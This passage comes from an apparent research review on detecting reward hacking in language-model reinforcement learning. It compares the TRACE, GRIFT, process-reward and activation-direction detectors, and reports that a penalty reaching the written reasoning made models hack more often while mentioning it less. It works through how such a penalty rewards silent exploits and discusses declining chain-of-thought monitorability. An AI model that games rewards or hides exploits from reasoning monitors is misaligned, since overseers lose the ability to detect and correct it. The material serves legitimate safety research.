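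They also used the fingerprints to repair partly hacked policies. They stopped reinforcement learning early, sampled new responses, kept those with correct answers, removed suspected exploits, and fine-tuned the policy on the rest. The table gives accuracy, counting only answers that did not depend on a hint in mathematics and code.

| | Mathematics | Code | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy before fine-tuning | 30.5% | 19.6% | 45.6% |
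| Continued reinforcement learning | 5.7% | 16.2% | 44.3% |
| Fine-tuned on a random selection | 32.0% | 15.9% | 48.3% |
| Fine-tuned on a TRACE selection | 35.0% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Fine-tuned on a GRIFT selection | 37.1% | 23.3% | 53.5% |
| Reinforcement learning without the loophole | 48.4% | 36.5% | – |

GRIFT gave the best result of the three selections on every task. In mathematics, 88 percent of the responses it kept were genuine, compared with 71 percent for TRACE. Training without the loophole still did much better, so it would have been more effective to remove the hints than to filter out their effects.

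### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

The simplest process signal is the reasoning a model writes before its answer, which can reveal an exploit if the model describes what it is doing. Training can destroy this signal. For example, Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) reports that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to a model's reasoning as well.

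In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) for a small training run that was not part of any production model. Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

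If the number of hacks rose by the same 26 percent, every 100 hacks at the start would have become 126 by the end, with silent hacks rising from 11 to 46 and openly discussed ones falling only from 89 to 80. A developer who counted hacking-related words would have seen a large improvement, even though hacking had become more common and much harder to see.

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the decline, although the comparison involves only two runs.

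Suppose that in a group of eight rollouts, six fail and two use the same exploit, but only one of those two discusses it in its reasoning. If a penalty detects the discussion and removes the reward, that rollout's advantage is −0.38 and the silent exploit's is +2.65. The update then makes the silent exploit more common.

### Observing a signal and rewarding it

If a developer only observes a process signal, the policy gets no direct reward for changing it. Once the signal enters the reward, the policy can increase its reward either by behaving better or by making the same behaviour look better. The written reasoning is especially vulnerable because the policy can change it without changing its answer. Wang, Joshi and colleagues expect the same problem if training penalizes high TRACE scores, since a policy might learn to make its exploit work only after the full reasoning, but they did not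 test this.

Using a process signal as a reward can improve performance on the intended task, as it did with the verdict-only PRM and Advantage Modification. But a developer who trains on a signal cannot also use it to confirm that the improvement is real. That requires a held-out test, an audit or a second process signal that played no part in training.

Filtering once, as in the GRIFT experiment, falls between only observing a signal and using it as a reward. The policy cannot adapt to the filter over hundreds of updates, although repeating the procedure would restore the pressure to adapt. It is safer to use the signal to find the loophole and remove it. In one test, Wang, Joshi and colleagues grouped responses by TRACE score and asked a language model to compare the groups. The comparison showed that the problem numbers revealed the answers, so a developer could delete those numbers from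 the prompts. Grouping responses by a judge's reading of the reasoning did not expose this loophole.

Written reasoning may become a weaker signal over time even if developers only observe it. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Jeffrey Wang, Aiden Low and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI experiments on two abilities that make written reasoning less informative. The first is solving problems without writing any reasoning. Models that were better at predicting text were better at this, and some changes in architecture also improved it. The second is controlling what the reasoning contains, which can increase with reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data. OpenAI calls its measures of these abilities imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

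### Exploits that nobody anticipated

None of these methods needs an exact description of an exploit in advance, but each can detect a new one only under certain conditions. TRACE requires the exploit to be easier than the task. GRIFT requires it to be common enough to form a cluster and recognizable to the expert from a few examples. A PRM can catch an exploit that involves a visibly wrong step, but it gave no protection against appended problems until the researchers noticed the trick and banned it. A judge that reads the reasoning can detect an exploit only if the policy reveals it there.

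The shortcut direction seems more general, because the sentences used to derive it never mention code or tests. However, Wu and Tang chose it from three candidates after seeing that it tracked hacking most closely in their environment. The other two, for deception and for awareness of being evaluated, worked less well there but might work better for another exploit. Gupta and Joshi note that the study tested only one exploit and that the method requires access to the model's internals.

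The researchers planted the loopholes in the TRACE and shortcut-direction experiments and in GRIFT's mathematics and code tests, so they knew what a successful detection would look like. GRIFT's logic questions had no planted loophole, but the researchers already knew that a policy could guess the answers. Hacks were also common in much of the data. If exploits were rare, a detector's false alarms could outnumber its correct detections, as with audits.

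Such a detector can still make audits more efficient. Suppose that 0.1 percent of accepted rollouts are exploits, and that the tenth of rollouts with the most suspicious scores contains 90 percent of them. A developer would then need about 330 audits within that tenth to have a 95 percent chance of finding an exploit, compared with 2,995 among all accepted rollouts. These audits would miss exploits with ordinary scores, so the developer would also need to audit some accepted rollouts chosen at random.
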